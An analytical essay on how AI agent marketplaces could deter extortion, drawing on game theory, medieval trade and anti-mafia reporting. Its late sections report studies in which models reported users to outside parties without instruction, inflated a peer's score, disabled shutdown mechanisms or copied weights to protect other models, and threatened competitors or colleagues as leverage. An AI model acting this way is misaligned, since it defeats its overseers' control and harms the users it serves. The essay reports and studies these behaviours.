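Lock-in removes the defence by raising s. A customer whose hosting company triples its fee overnight may have a cheaper host available but can't move its data and software by morning. With a month's notice, it probably could. Notice periods and portable data formats therefore protect customers even if nobody punishes the host.

A monopoly lowers the outside option itself, because a customer that leaves has to go without the service. With the payoffs above, an extortioner can take about two-thirds of a cent more for each cent that the target's outside option falls. Scarce partners have a similar effect. If there is only one other supplier and it knows the customer has nowhere else to go, it can make the same demand.

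An outside option helps a target only if it is better than what the target could get by staying and refusing to cooperate. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* reports the same threshold in models where players can sit a game out. Cooperators, defectors and players who sit out can coexist if sitting out yields more than mutual defection, but the population usually cycles between the three without settling.

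Ending a relationship does not protect an agent from harm that the extortioner can do without one. The shop in the earlier example had no dealings with the rival that threatened it with junk orders, so it had no relationship to end. A former partner that still holds a customer's confidential data can threaten to publish it after the customer leaves. An agent can reduce this risk only in advance, by limiting what it reveals to its partners.

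### When the extortioner can leave

An extortioner can also use the power to end dealings. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) gave this power to one side only. They divided 167 biology students at Kiel and Hamburg into groups. In each group, a "double player" played 60 rounds of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against two "single players" at once, with the same payoffs as in the 2014 experiment. In 17 groups, nobody could replace anyone. The other 29 groups had a third single player, who earned nothing while sitting out. Every ten rounds, the double player could swap one of the two active partners for the one sitting out.

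Without replacement, a single player can always get at least 10 cents a round by defecting. Replacement removes that guarantee, because a player who defects may soon be earning nothing. In theory, this raises the most that a double player can get in a lasting arrangement from 43.3 cents to nearly 50.

| | No replacement | Replacement, double player extorts | Replacement, double player does not extort |
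|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 17 | 13 | 16 |
| Double player's earnings per interaction (cents) | 20.7 | 27.1 | 22.1 |
| Single players' earnings per interaction (cents) | 18.8 | 16.1 | 22.1 |
| Double player's rate of cooperation | 39% | 37% | 52% |
| Single players' rate of cooperation | 42% | 59% | 52% |

Hilbe and colleagues classed a double player as an extortioner if it cooperated at least 10 per cent less than its partners did and its least cooperative partner earned less than its most cooperative one. Thirteen of the 29 double players that could replace partners met both conditions, compared with one of the 17 that could not.

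The extortioners used replacement much as other extortioners use defection. Across all groups with replacement, double players replaced 51 per cent of partners who had cooperated in at most half of the rounds, and 17 per cent of those who had cooperated more. In an extortioner's group, the least cooperative partner played only 30 of the 60 rounds and earned €4.59, compared with €7.53 in the other groups. Few partners resisted, and extortioners soon replaced most of those who did. In questionnaires, many of the replaced students seemed to regret resisting.

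The 16.1 cents also excludes the rounds that partners sat out. One of the three was always inactive, so an extortioner's partners each averaged about 10.7 cents a round over the whole game, barely more than players get from constant mutual defection.

The gap between 27.1 and 22.1 cents may overstate what a player gains by deciding to extort. The definition selects double players whose partners cooperated more than they did, and such players would tend to earn more whatever their intentions. Comparing all double players avoids this problem. They averaged 24.3 cents with the power to replace partners and 20.7 without it, so the power was valuable even though most players with it did not extort anyone.

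The single players could not leave, so the experiment does not show how extortioners fare when both sides can leave. Its setup resembles the position of a seller's agent on a dominant marketplace that can delist the agent and replace it with another seller. The agent's best protection is probably a second marketplace where it could sell instead.

### Leaving instead of punishing

People who can leave a bad partner have less need to punish. In *Partner choice versus punishment in human Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2016), Barclay and Raihani predicted that punishment would be more common among people who cannot leave. They tested this by comparing cooperation and punishment in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with and without partner choice.

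Punishing can also drive away future partners. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates of how easily others can switch partners* reports an experiment in which American and Japanese participants entrusted points to a partner, who returned either half or a fifth. The participants could then pay to punish that partner. Punishing made others less likely to choose the punisher, and participants who thought that others could easily switch partners punished less. A target that punishes an extortioner in an open market may therefore put off honest agents, especially if they see the punishment but not the extortion that provoked it.

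People are also better at avoiding bad partners than at leaving them. *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* reports experiments in which groups of 24 people could cut links with partners and form new ones. Being able to change partners, even only occasionally, substantially increased cooperation. But with the usual payoffs, cooperators mostly refused new links with defectors and seldom cut the links they already had with them. They cut links more often only after the researchers changed the payoffs. A developer could give an AI agent a fixed rule for ending a relationship, such as the switching-cost formula, to avoid this reluctance.

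The freedom to leave also lets cheats escape punishment. In *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025), players can change partners after any round, and new partners know nothing about each other's past. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, and one pair in ten breaks up by chance after each round. If everyone else cooperates from the start, a player who also cooperates gets 2 a round, while one who defects against each new partner and then leaves gets 3.

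To stop cheats from moving from partner to partner, players can defect in the first round with every new partner and cooperate only with one that stays. Honest players then average 1.8 a round, while a cheat who sits through the first round, defects in the second and leaves averages about 1.4. But honest targets who leave an extortioner also lose the first round with their next partner.

Despite this, Graser and colleagues found more cooperation when players could leave. In their simulations with 100 players, average cooperation was 42 per cent higher, though the exact figure depends on the range of benefits they chose. For every combination of benefits and breakup rates they tried, cooperation was at least as high as when players couldn't leave. One reason for the increase is that dependable players stay together, while cheats keep returning to a pool that contains many other cheats. Players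 don't need to share information for this to work, but their relationships must be able to last.

### From one agent's exit to exclusion

When an agent deals with each partner only once, it has no future dealings to withhold from an extortioner. Refusal can then deter extortion only if other agents hear about it and refuse to deal with the extortioner. Their exclusion of the extortioner turns its many one-off dealings into something like one long relationship with the market.

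*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) analyses players who change partners every round. In one arrangement, nobody shares information. A player who meets a defector starts defecting against everyone, so defection spreads, and fear of the collapse can deter the first offence. This is dangerous in a market, because one mistake can destroy cooperation for everyone. It is also slow. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so in a market of 1,000 agents defection takes at least ten rounds to reach everyone.

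The other arrangement gives each player a public label. A player in good standing loses that status by cheating, and its partners then punish it for a set number of rounds. If it accepts the punishment, it regains its good standing. Partners need to know only the label, but whoever updates it must also know whether a player defected against an offender, because that should not count as an offence.

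A record shared among AI agents has to identify the offender, describe the offence and show who was at fault. An average rating can't do this, and in D'Arcangelo and colleagues' trust game it helped trustees sustain unequal deals. To expose an implicit extortioner, agents need a record of how it responds to its partners' moves, or a verdict from someone who has examined such a record.

How long exclusion should last depends on how often the market detects extortion. An extortioner with a factor of 3 earns 7.3 cents a round more than it would by being fair, or about €4.40 over 60 rounds. If exclusion costs it 30 cents a round and the market always detects extortion, 15 rounds are enough to cancel the gain. If the market detects one case in four, exclusion has to last 59 rounds.

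Longer exclusion does more damage when the record is wrong. If the market wrongly lists an honest agent once in every 1,000 rounds of trading, exclusions of 59 rounds keep it out about 6 per cent of the time. With one mistake in every 100 rounds, they keep it out 37 per cent of the time. Permanent exclusion would eventually remove every honest agent, which is a good reason to let offenders return.

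Exclusion also has to cover nearly the whole market. Suppose the extortioner needs a new target every 60 rounds and approaches one agent per round until somebody accepts. If half the market refuses, the extortioner loses only one round per target on average. Playing fair would give it a higher payoff only if it lost about 14.5 rounds per target, which would require about 94 per cent of agents to refuse. An AI agent that can contact thousands of others in a minute loses hardly any time to refusals, so it may need only a few willing partners.

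Another difficulty is that some agents may keep dealing with the offender. An extortioner that treats everyone badly is a poor partner, so others have their own reasons to avoid it. But one that extorts only small agents can offer large agents terms that each gains by accepting. The market could exclude the offender's partners too, but exclusion could then spread widely. If every agent has 20 partners, excluding an offender and its partners removes 21 agents, and going one step further could remove about 400. A false entry would also do far more harm. The market would probably do better to exclude only the partners that knowingly help with the extortion.

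### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical example of exclusion comes from the Maghribis, a group of Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They employed agents overseas, who could easily have stolen or misreported the proceeds. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), Greif used the geniza documents, a large collection of papers from medieval Cairo, to argue that the merchants controlled their agents through a "coalition" based on reputation. Greif's *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993) adds a game-theoretic model in which members share information about agents and expect one another not to hire those who have cheated.

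In the model, a merchant would take part in a boycott without pressure from the others because an agent with a clean record is cheaper to keep honest. Suppose an agent could steal 20 from a cargo. If he has a clean record, he can expect 10 more voyages for this merchant and 30 for others, and he would lose all 40 by stealing. The merchant can keep him honest by paying him 0.5 a voyage more than he could earn in other work. An agent whom the other merchants already refuse to hire has only 10 voyages to lose, so he would need 2 more a voyage. The boycott therefore does not depend on a second boycott against merchants who break it.

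*Trading on Reputation*, an article in Reason, explains that the traders also often switched roles, so the same man could be the principal in one transaction and the agent in the next. Greif considers this crucial to the coalition. As a result, a trader who cheated as an agent could lose his own access to trustworthy agents.

Edwards and Ogilvie reject this account in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2011). They find that none of the examples offered as evidence shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce agreements with their agents. But they accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts informally. Greif had already answered an earlier version of their argument in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), where he analysed the surviving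 sources quantitatively and concluded that the law played only a "marginal role" in solving problems with agents in long-distance trade.

Both sides accept that reputation had some effect, but they disagree on whether merchants excluded cheats collectively and whether they could have managed without courts. The case is therefore weak evidence that exclusion can work without a legal system. Even if Greif is right, his traders belonged to one community and wrote to one another regularly, and most AI agents on an open platform will have less in common.

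The merchants also had imperfect information, and an honest agent could lose a cargo to bad luck. *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants* (2008) models their punishments more closely on historical practice and argues that those practices may have been necessary to sustain cooperation under this uncertainty. A marketplace of AI agents has the same problem whenever a failed delivery could be either an accident or a punishment.

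### Reputation among language models

The largest relevant test with AI agents, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared reputation with other ways of supporting cooperation. Six language models from 2024 and 2025, each told to maximise its own points, played one another in five games and made more than 50,000 decisions. Four games were social dilemmas, in which each player has a selfish reason not to cooperate, and the fifth was a coordination game used for comparison.

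The researchers played each game without any mechanism and then added one at a time:

- Repetition kept the same players together for many rounds.
- Reputation gave each player new partners at random every round and showed it their recent history. One version covered only a partner's own interactions, and the other also covered those of its earlier partners, their partners, and so on.
- Mediation let players hand their decision to a third party whose plan they knew in advance.
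- Contracts let players agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

The scores below are averages over the four dilemmas, where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 the result if everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the better-scoring models became more common. They could not do this for reputation.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
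|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support full cooperation among rational players, provided that any repeated game is likely enough to continue. The gap between 0.227 and 0.801 therefore reflects how well the models used each mechanism. The difference between the two versions of reputation is less certain, because it is smaller than the reported margins of error.

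The models were much better at punishing bad records than at rewarding good ones. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. A good record therefore brought little benefit, so the models had little reason to protect one.

Part of the trouble may be that a model that defects to punish a cheat looks like a cheat to its next partner, unless that partner can see why it defected. The fuller version of reputation supplied this information, which in theory makes such punishment sustainable, but the models did no better with it. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the extra history may have become clutter. Contracts state the new incentives openly, whereas a model using reputation has to interpret a history,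 predict what its partner will do and decide how to respond. In 58 per cent of their reasoning under reputation, the models mentioned uncertainty about what the other players intended or would do.

The models also had no agreed rule for judging one another, and a few uncooperative players could spoil the records of many others. When reputations were tracked, the models cooperated more as further rounds became less likely, although a good reputation should then be less valuable. This suggests that they did not reason well about the future.

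Tewolde warns that these results apply to particular versions of each mechanism, and that another version of reputation might do better. CoopEval tests social dilemmas, not threats. No agent threatened harm to back a demand, and none could refuse a partner, so a model could respond to a bad record only by defecting. Letting agents refuse partners might work better than reputation did, because a refusal may not look like cheating. Nobody has yet tested this in CoopEval, and Tewolde lists the mechanisms' performance against deceptive or exploitative opponents as ongoing work.

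Contracts scored high overall, but the agents did not share the gains equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A mechanism that raises total earnings can still leave an accommodating agent open to hard bargaining, and perhaps to extortion.

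The results suggest that exclusion would work better if agents received a short verdict with a fixed rule, such as "do not deal with this agent until March", than if each had to interpret a long history. Somebody would then have to reach the verdict, as courts do when they keep records of offenders. The market also needs a rule for agents with no record, because the models treated them better than partners that had just cooperated. Starting newcomers on small transactions would reduce what an extortioner gains by returning under a new name, but it would also delay honest newcomers.

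## Reporting to an enforcement body

A shared blacklist depends on good decisions about whom to list, which traders often lack the time or evidence to make. An enforcement body can make those decisions instead, and it can impose penalties that trading partners cannot, such as fines, forfeited deposits and removal from a platform. But it usually learns about extortion from reports, and a report must pass through several stages before it leads to a penalty.

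### From a threat to a sanction

The table gives an illustrative chance of getting through each stage for a case that has got through the earlier ones.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The target notices the extortion | Implicit extortion looks like bad luck or an unreliable partner | 80% |
| The target reports it | Reporting takes effort, invites retaliation or reveals that the target paid | 30% |
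| The evidence holds up | Nobody kept a record, or either side could have altered it | 70% |
| The body finds against the extortioner | The norm is unclear, or the body makes a mistake | 80% |
| The extortioner bears the sanction | The agent has dropped its identity or has nothing to lose | 75% |

Multiplying these chances gives about 0.10, the value used earlier for q, the chance that the shop's rival is sanctioned. Without enforcement, the rival expected to gain 4.4.

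Reporting by targets is the weakest stage, and improving it would raise q the most. If every target that noticed extortion reported it, q would rise to 0.34, compared with only 0.13 if the body always found against a guilty extortioner. With q at 0.34, a sanction of just over 13 would deter the rival, down from about 44. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because targets tend to report their strongest cases first, so the extra reports would have weaker evidence.

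A single message can prove an explicit threat if the enforcement body can confirm who sent it. Implicit extortion is harder to prove because even a long record of play may be equally consistent with an unreliable partner. An agent that has gradually learned to give in may never report the extortion.

A sanction deters other extortioners only if they learn of it. A program that cannot look up past sanctions will go on acting as if q were zero unless its developer changes it in response to them. Publishing sanctions also shows targets that reporting works, which could lead to more reports.

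### Whether the target reports

Reporting is worthwhile for the target if

u(A + B) > K + vL

Here, u is the chance that the body upholds the report, A is the compensation the target would then receive, and B is the value of being protected from further demands. K is the cost of reporting, v is the chance of retaliation, and L is the loss it would cause.

Suppose the shop has paid the rival 10 and could get it back. Protection is worth 8, a report costs 2, and retaliation would cost 15. The other conditions vary in the next table.

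| Case | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Does the shop report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.5, v = 0.3 | 9.0 | 6.5 | Yes |
| The body upholds fewer reports (u = 0.3) | 5.4 | 6.5 | No |
| Retaliation is more likely (v = 0.5) | 9.0 | 9.5 | No |
| The shop refused and the rival backed down, so A = 0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | No |
| The body upholds fewer reports but keeps the shop's name secret (u = 0.3, v = 0.1) | 5.4 | 3.5 | Yes |

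Targets may therefore leave most failed threats unreported, although these are equally useful evidence against the extortioner. The last row shows that confidentiality can make up for a body that upholds few reports. Confidentiality works less well when the extortioner has threatened only one target and can easily guess who complained.

The condition leaves out the rival's fine of 50 and the benefit to other shops that the rival would have threatened next. A target that counts only its own gains will report too rarely. The body could give the target a share of the fine, but that would also reward false reports.

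An AI agent could get around this by reporting every threat automatically. This policy would sometimes leave its principal worse off, but an extortioner that knew about it would expect a higher q before making any demand. Threatening the target to keep it quiet would also be pointless, since the target would report anyway. But the extortioner might still retaliate to frighten other targets.

### Certainty and severity

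Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) treats crime as a choice people make by weighing its gains against the risk of punishment. An offender who gains g and faces a fine of F with probability q ends up with g − qF on average. If the offender cares only about this average, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of paying it. Catching offenders is expensive, while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so the cheapest policy would seem to be a very large fine that the authorities seldom impose. However, offenders who like taking risks respond more to a higher chance of punishment, while those who dislike it respond more to a larger fine.

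The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence on human offenders in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Lengthening already long prison sentences seems to deter little extra crime, whereas police can deter crime by making it look likely that they will catch the offender. For extortion, this suggests that enforcement bodies should put more effort into getting reports and identifying offenders than into raising fines.

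Nagin's finding is about people, and it may not apply to every AI agent. An agent that reads the rules and calculates its expected gain might respond to severity in line with Becker's formula. An agent that learns from its own rewards has to experience sanctions before they can deter it. A 1 per cent chance of a 1,000 fine and a 10 per cent chance of a 100 fine both cost an average of 10 per attempt, but about 37 per cent of learners facing the first penalty would make 100 attempts without being fined, compared with about one in 38,000 facing the second.

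Raising the fine also stops adding deterrence once the fine exceeds what the rival can lose. If the rival can abandon its account and lose only a deposit of 50, a fine of 500 deters it no more than a fine of 50. The body then needs to sanction at least 9 per cent of the rival's threats to make them unprofitable, however large the fine.

### A judge without police

An enforcement body that cannot seize anything may still be able to make offenders pay. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models the medieval law merchant, a system of commercial law in which private judges settled disputes between traders. Its main example is the Champagne fairs, which drew merchants from across Europe in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A merchant who cheated could be far away before anyone noticed, and the judge could not bring him back.

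In the model, traders meet a new partner every time and know nothing about that partner's past. Honest trade earns each of them 1. If one cheats, he gets α, which is more than 1, and his partner loses β. If both cheat, both get nothing. Each meeting goes through six steps:

1. Each trader can pay Q to ask the judge whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, and each is honest or cheats.
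3. A trader who was cheated can complain at a cost of C, but only if he paid for a query first.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages of J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force him.
6. The judge permanently records any judgment that remains unpaid.

Traders deal honestly with partners who have made a query and have a clean record. They cheat everyone else, which Milgrom and colleagues say can also be read as refusing to trade. A trader who ignores a judgment therefore loses all his future trade.

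Suppose that α is 3, a query costs 0.2 and a complaint costs 1. Traders value each future trade at 90 per cent of the one before it, a discount factor (δ) of 0.9. A clean record is then worth (1 − 0.2) × 0.9/0.1 = 7.2. With damages of 4, every step is worthwhile for the trader who has to take it:

| Decision | Cost | What the trader gets for it |
|---|---|---|
| Query the judge | 0.2 | An honest trade worth 1 and the right to complain |
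| Trade honestly | Gives up the extra 2 from cheating | Avoids damages of 4 |
| Complain after being cheated | 1 | Damages of 4 |
| Pay the damages | 4 | Keeps a clean record worth 7.2 |

Any damages between 2 and 7.2 would deter cheating here. Smaller damages would make cheating profitable, and a cheat would refuse to pay larger ones. The victim would expect this refusal and not complain, so a harsher judgment could lead to less enforcement. If traders met less often and δ fell to 0.7, a clean record would be worth less than 1.9, so no level of damages would keep them honest.

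Milgrom and colleagues give the general condition as

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

where f(J) is what it costs a cheat to pay damages of J, including anything lost in the transfer. The system can survive quite high costs. In one of their examples, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, a query takes a third of the profit, a complaint costs three times the profit, and half of any damages disappear on the way to the victim. Honesty still holds if δ is at least 0.9.

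The system works because only traders who query a partner's record can complain. Checking helps deter cheating against everybody, so traders would normally be tempted to leave it to others. Under this rule they have to check to protect themselves, and their fees can pay the judge even when there are no disputes. If everyone follows the rules, nobody cheats, complains or pays damages, so traders pay only the fee.

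Scholars disagree about how well this model describes the real fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, conclude that public institutions enforced contracts there, not private or corporate arrangements. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that the fairs controlled who came in and locked up merchants caught cheating. The model shows that a judge without police could keep trade honest under certain conditions, but the fairs are weak evidence that this happened.

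A marketplace for AI agents could copy the design fairly cheaply. An automated query would cost almost nothing, and its answer ("no unpaid judgments") is much simpler than the histories that confused the language models in CoopEval. The design's other assumptions would be harder to meet. It assumes that the judge always finds out who cheated, but extortion can be difficult to prove. It also assumes that traders cannot change their names, but an AI agent that could get a new identity for 3 would do so rather than pay damages of 4.

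The judge's record also does not deter an extortioner that does not need to trade. The shop's rival can send junk orders without a clean record, so the record matters to it only if it sells in the same marketplace. A similar problem would arise if several marketplaces kept separate records. Milgrom and colleagues point out that merchants could have cheated at a smaller fair and then returned to Champagne with their rights intact, and they consider trade outside a single centre a gap in their model.

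### Protection rackets in Sicily

The Mafia has long demanded protection money, known as the *pizzo*, from Sicilian businesses, which can pay, refuse or report the extortioner to the authorities. *The Addio Pizzo movement* (Elsenbroich, 2016) describes how the Italian state changed its treatment of these businesses. Before 1992, it often fined those that paid, treating payment as collusion. This had little success, partly because people feared the Mafia more than the state. Since then, the state has offered protection, relocation and compensation to those who resist or report. In terms of the reporting condition, it stopped penalising silence and tried to raise A and B and lower v.

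Addiopizzo ("goodbye, pizzo") is a grassroots movement that tries to influence the same decision. It began in 2004, when seven students put up stickers around Palermo saying that a society that pays the pizzo has no dignity. Businesses that join pledge not to pay, and a committee that includes professors, entrepreneurs and members of other anti-racket groups checks their finances. Members can display a sticker, which lets customers choose shops that do not pay. The movement also helps members report extortion and takes part in trials. By 2016 it had about 1,000 businesses and 12,000 consumers, but around 80 per cent of businesses were still paying.

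Elsenbroich also cites a study of recorded extortion cases in Sicily, in which roughly 60 per cent of victims paid and got nothing in return, 6 per cent paid and benefited, and 27 per cent resisted. The share who resist is probably lower among all victims, since those who pay quietly are less likely to appear in the records. Fear, shame and the risk of prosecution for collusion all discourage reporting. The fear has some basis, because extortioners who targeted property went beyond warnings and damaged it in 63 per cent of cases.

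In Elsenbroich's simulation, a business pays if the pizzo is smaller than the potential damage multiplied by the chance of punishment. In one version, a business that sees others nearby resisting divides this chance by the number of resisters. Suppose the pizzo is 10, the potential damage is 100 and the business initially estimates a 30 per cent chance of punishment. Its expected loss from refusing is 30, so refusing becomes cheaper than paying only when it sees four resisters, and each business waits for others to resist first.

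This helps to explain the value of a public pledge. A sticker in the window reassures neighbouring businesses by letting them count how many others refuse, which they can't do if refusals are secret. Publicity about punishment, however, helps the extorters. In an earlier version of the model, rackets took hold only if potential victims could see or hear about what happened to those who refused.

*Simulating protection rackets* (Nardin, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2016) presents a more detailed model, the Palermo Scenario, for testing combinations of legal and social measures. Its agents are businesses, consumers, members of the Mafia, the state and an organisation like Addiopizzo. Businesses decide whether to pay by weighing their own costs and two conflicting norms, one in favour of paying and one against. A norm grows stronger as businesses see others follow it or see violators punished.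 Businesses that refuse to pay then decide whether to report the demand, and another pair of norms favours or opposes reporting. Only businesses that have refused to pay can join the organisation.

The state in this model can imprison extortioners, compensate victims and publicise its successes. It can also get evidence without voluntary reports. When the police catch an extortioner, they may find a ledger of who paid, and they can then press those businesses to cooperate. Payment logs could similarly show which AI agents paid, even if no target came forward.

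Elsenbroich found that an established racket is hard to undermine unless civic engagement and law enforcement work together. That fits the reporting condition, because a norm of resistance produces few reports if the state cannot protect the people who make them, and police can do little without witnesses. But Elsenbroich set the model's values for pizzo, income and damage to be roughly proportionate rather than fitting them to data, and warns that the model cannot produce policy advice. The model supports the idea that civic engagement and law enforcement reinforce each other, but gives little indication of how much of either a real city or marketplace would need.

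### Would a language model report?

Researchers have mostly tested whether language models report the people they work for. In *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026) put together 330 fictional workplace scenarios set in companies, schools and police forces. In each, an agent with access to 11 files does an ordinary task, such as summarising documents. Five of the files contain evidence of a problem, five are routine, and one lists contacts inside and outside the organisation. In one scenario, a company's home batteries have caught fire and burned people, and an internal memo concludes that the law requires a report.

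Researchers tested ten models, and six reported users to somebody without being told to. Several, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in about 3 to 30 per cent of cases. When the researchers changed the operator's instructions, almost all the models reported users in more than 75 per cent of cases. An operator's instructions therefore seem to affect reporting more than a model's own tendency to report, at least in these scenarios.

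A high reporting rate is not necessarily good. Some scenarios involve public danger, but others involve personal matters, such as a user looking for a new job, where a report would only harm the user. Jeong and colleagues also found several cases in which Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out that an organisation was monitoring its employees and emailed outside regulators about it.

An extorted agent is in a different position because it is the target. Its principal would usually want to know, so telling the principal should cause little conflict. Reporting to a marketplace or regulator could reveal confidential information, so the agent needs permission to report, ideally with a fixed recipient and a list of what it may disclose. The experiment does not show how often an agent would use such permission against another agent that threatened it.

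Developers also have to decide who can turn reporting off. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, distinguishes root-level rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. A duty to report extortion could be either. If it were a default, a company could keep its agent from reporting extortion that embarrassed the company or was committed by another of its agents. A root-level rule would prevent this, but it would also lead agents to report ordinary warnings and hard bargains that they had mistaken for extortion.

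### Reporting another model

AI agents that serve as witnesses or judges in a marketplace might protect other agents. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz led by Dawn Song, tested eight models in situations where doing the assigned task faithfully would lead to another model being shut down. All eight sometimes protected the other model, although nobody had asked them to.

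Their later paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the set-up in detail. The model under test works for a fictional company called OpenBrain. In one task, it marks another agent's answers, and company policy is to shut down any agent that scores below a threshold. The other agent's true score is below the threshold. The model also has a stored memory of earlier trust games with this agent, including a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one.

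Some models raised the score to keep the peer above the threshold. Others disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the peer's weights to another server. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism for a good peer in 99.7 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, arguing that the other model should be able to appeal first. An open refusal would do less damage to an enforcement body, because it would know it needed another judge.

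A bad peer is the closest the study comes to an extortioner. Models protected bad peers less than good ones, but every model in the version Kahn describes still protected bad peers to some degree. An agent might therefore withhold evidence even against a partner that had treated it badly. If so, an enforcement body that relied on AI witnesses might get more honest reports by fining or suspending offenders than by shutting them down, though the study did not test milder sanctions.

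Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* suggested instead that the models may be imitating human behaviour in their training data, or may have recognised that the situation was a simulation. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome without implying that the models have a motive. The outcome matters most to an enforcement body, but the cause affects whether the same behaviour would occur in a real marketplace.

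There are reasons to doubt that models protect one another in general. GPT-5.2, which took part in this study, was one of the models that threatened a colleague with shutdown in Manager Coercion Bench. The usual OpenBrain scenario also gives the two agents the same model name and distinguishes them only by a number. None of the models had suffered a loss that a report could help recover. An experiment on extortion would need to include such a loss and compare reports against a stranger with reports against a copy of the same model.

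### Who could receive the report

In a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, divide deployments into three tiers according to who governs them. Applied to extortion, these suggest different recipients:

| Setting | Who could act on a report | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs all the agents | The organisation, which can stop or change any of them | It may prefer to hide the problem |
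| Several organisations share a platform under agreed rules | The platform operator, which can check logs, hold deposits and suspend accounts | Its powers end at the edge of the platform |
| Agents meet on the open internet | The extortioner's principal, its hosting company, the police or a regulator | Nobody governs the whole setting, and the principal may be hard to find |

A platform operator can probably act fastest, because it already has the messages and controls access. Telling the extortioner's principal may also work if the agent is threatening people without the principal's knowledge, but would achieve nothing if the principal planned the extortion. Police and regulators can act beyond a single platform, but they act against people and companies, so somebody must first trace the agent to one. Reid and colleagues warn more generally that control moves further from the deploying organisation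 with each tier, and that no existing actor is responsible for some risks.

Governments can also make reporting mandatory. Since May 2025, Australia has required businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million, and certain operators of critical infrastructure, to report any ransomware or other cyber-extortion payment within 72 hours. The report goes to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-security and intelligence agency, and covers the attack, the demand, the payment and any communication with the extortioner. The law allows payment and restricts how the government can use the information against the business that reports it.

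A duty of this kind adds the expected penalty for silence to the benefits of reporting. In the earlier example where retaliation was more likely, the shop stayed silent because reporting would have cost 9.5 and brought in 9. An expected penalty of just over 0.5 would change its decision. The limits on using the information also help, because a business that fears prosecution over its own security failures has another reason to keep quiet.

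The Australian reporting duty applies only once somebody has paid. If 30 of 100 targets pay and all 30 report it, the agency learns of the other 70 demands only if those targets volunteer a report. It can't work out the payment rate from the mandatory reports alone, and it misses extortioners whose threats have so far failed. A business that pays and doesn't report it also gives the extortioner a new threat to make, which is to expose the secret payment.

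A marketplace for AI agents could require agents to report extortion demands as well as payments, since filing a report takes an agent almost no effort. A large company's agents might then file thousands of reports a day, many of them about hard bargaining or harmless bluffs. The operator could group reports by sender and investigate only after several unrelated targets had complained. This would make better use of its time but let a new extortioner make a few attempts before being investigated.

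## False reports, retaliation and abuse of the enforcer's power

Anyone who can report to an enforcement body can use some of its power. An agent can file a false report to get rid of a competitor, and an extortioner can demand payment for not reporting somebody. The body may also punish agents that refuse to pay it.

### "Pay or I report you"

Suppose a marketplace's sanction costs an agent 50, and a report leads to a sanction for 80 per cent of guilty agents and 5 per cent of innocent ones. An agent that cares only about its average loss will pay up to 40 to prevent a report if it is guilty, and up to 2.5 if it is innocent.

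The threat to report is therefore most lucrative when the accusation is true. A guilty agent that pays 20 for silence saves 20 on average, and the blackmailer probably earns more than it would have from an honest report. The enforcement body never learns of the offence, which now costs the offender half as much as intended. The blackmailer can also demand another payment later.

Innocent agents depend on the enforcer to judge reports accurately. If it removed every agent that anyone reported, an innocent agent would pay as much as a guilty one to avoid being reported. The threat of a report would also be easy to believe, because a report costs very little to file, unlike an attack with junk orders. A competitor that might gain customers from a successful report would be believed even without a reputation for carrying out threats.

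*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes rare cases in simulated markets where language-model agents, without being instructed to, threatened to report competitors as leverage. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) reports that some eBay sellers complained of buyers blackmailing them over feedback, although the evidence is anecdotal.

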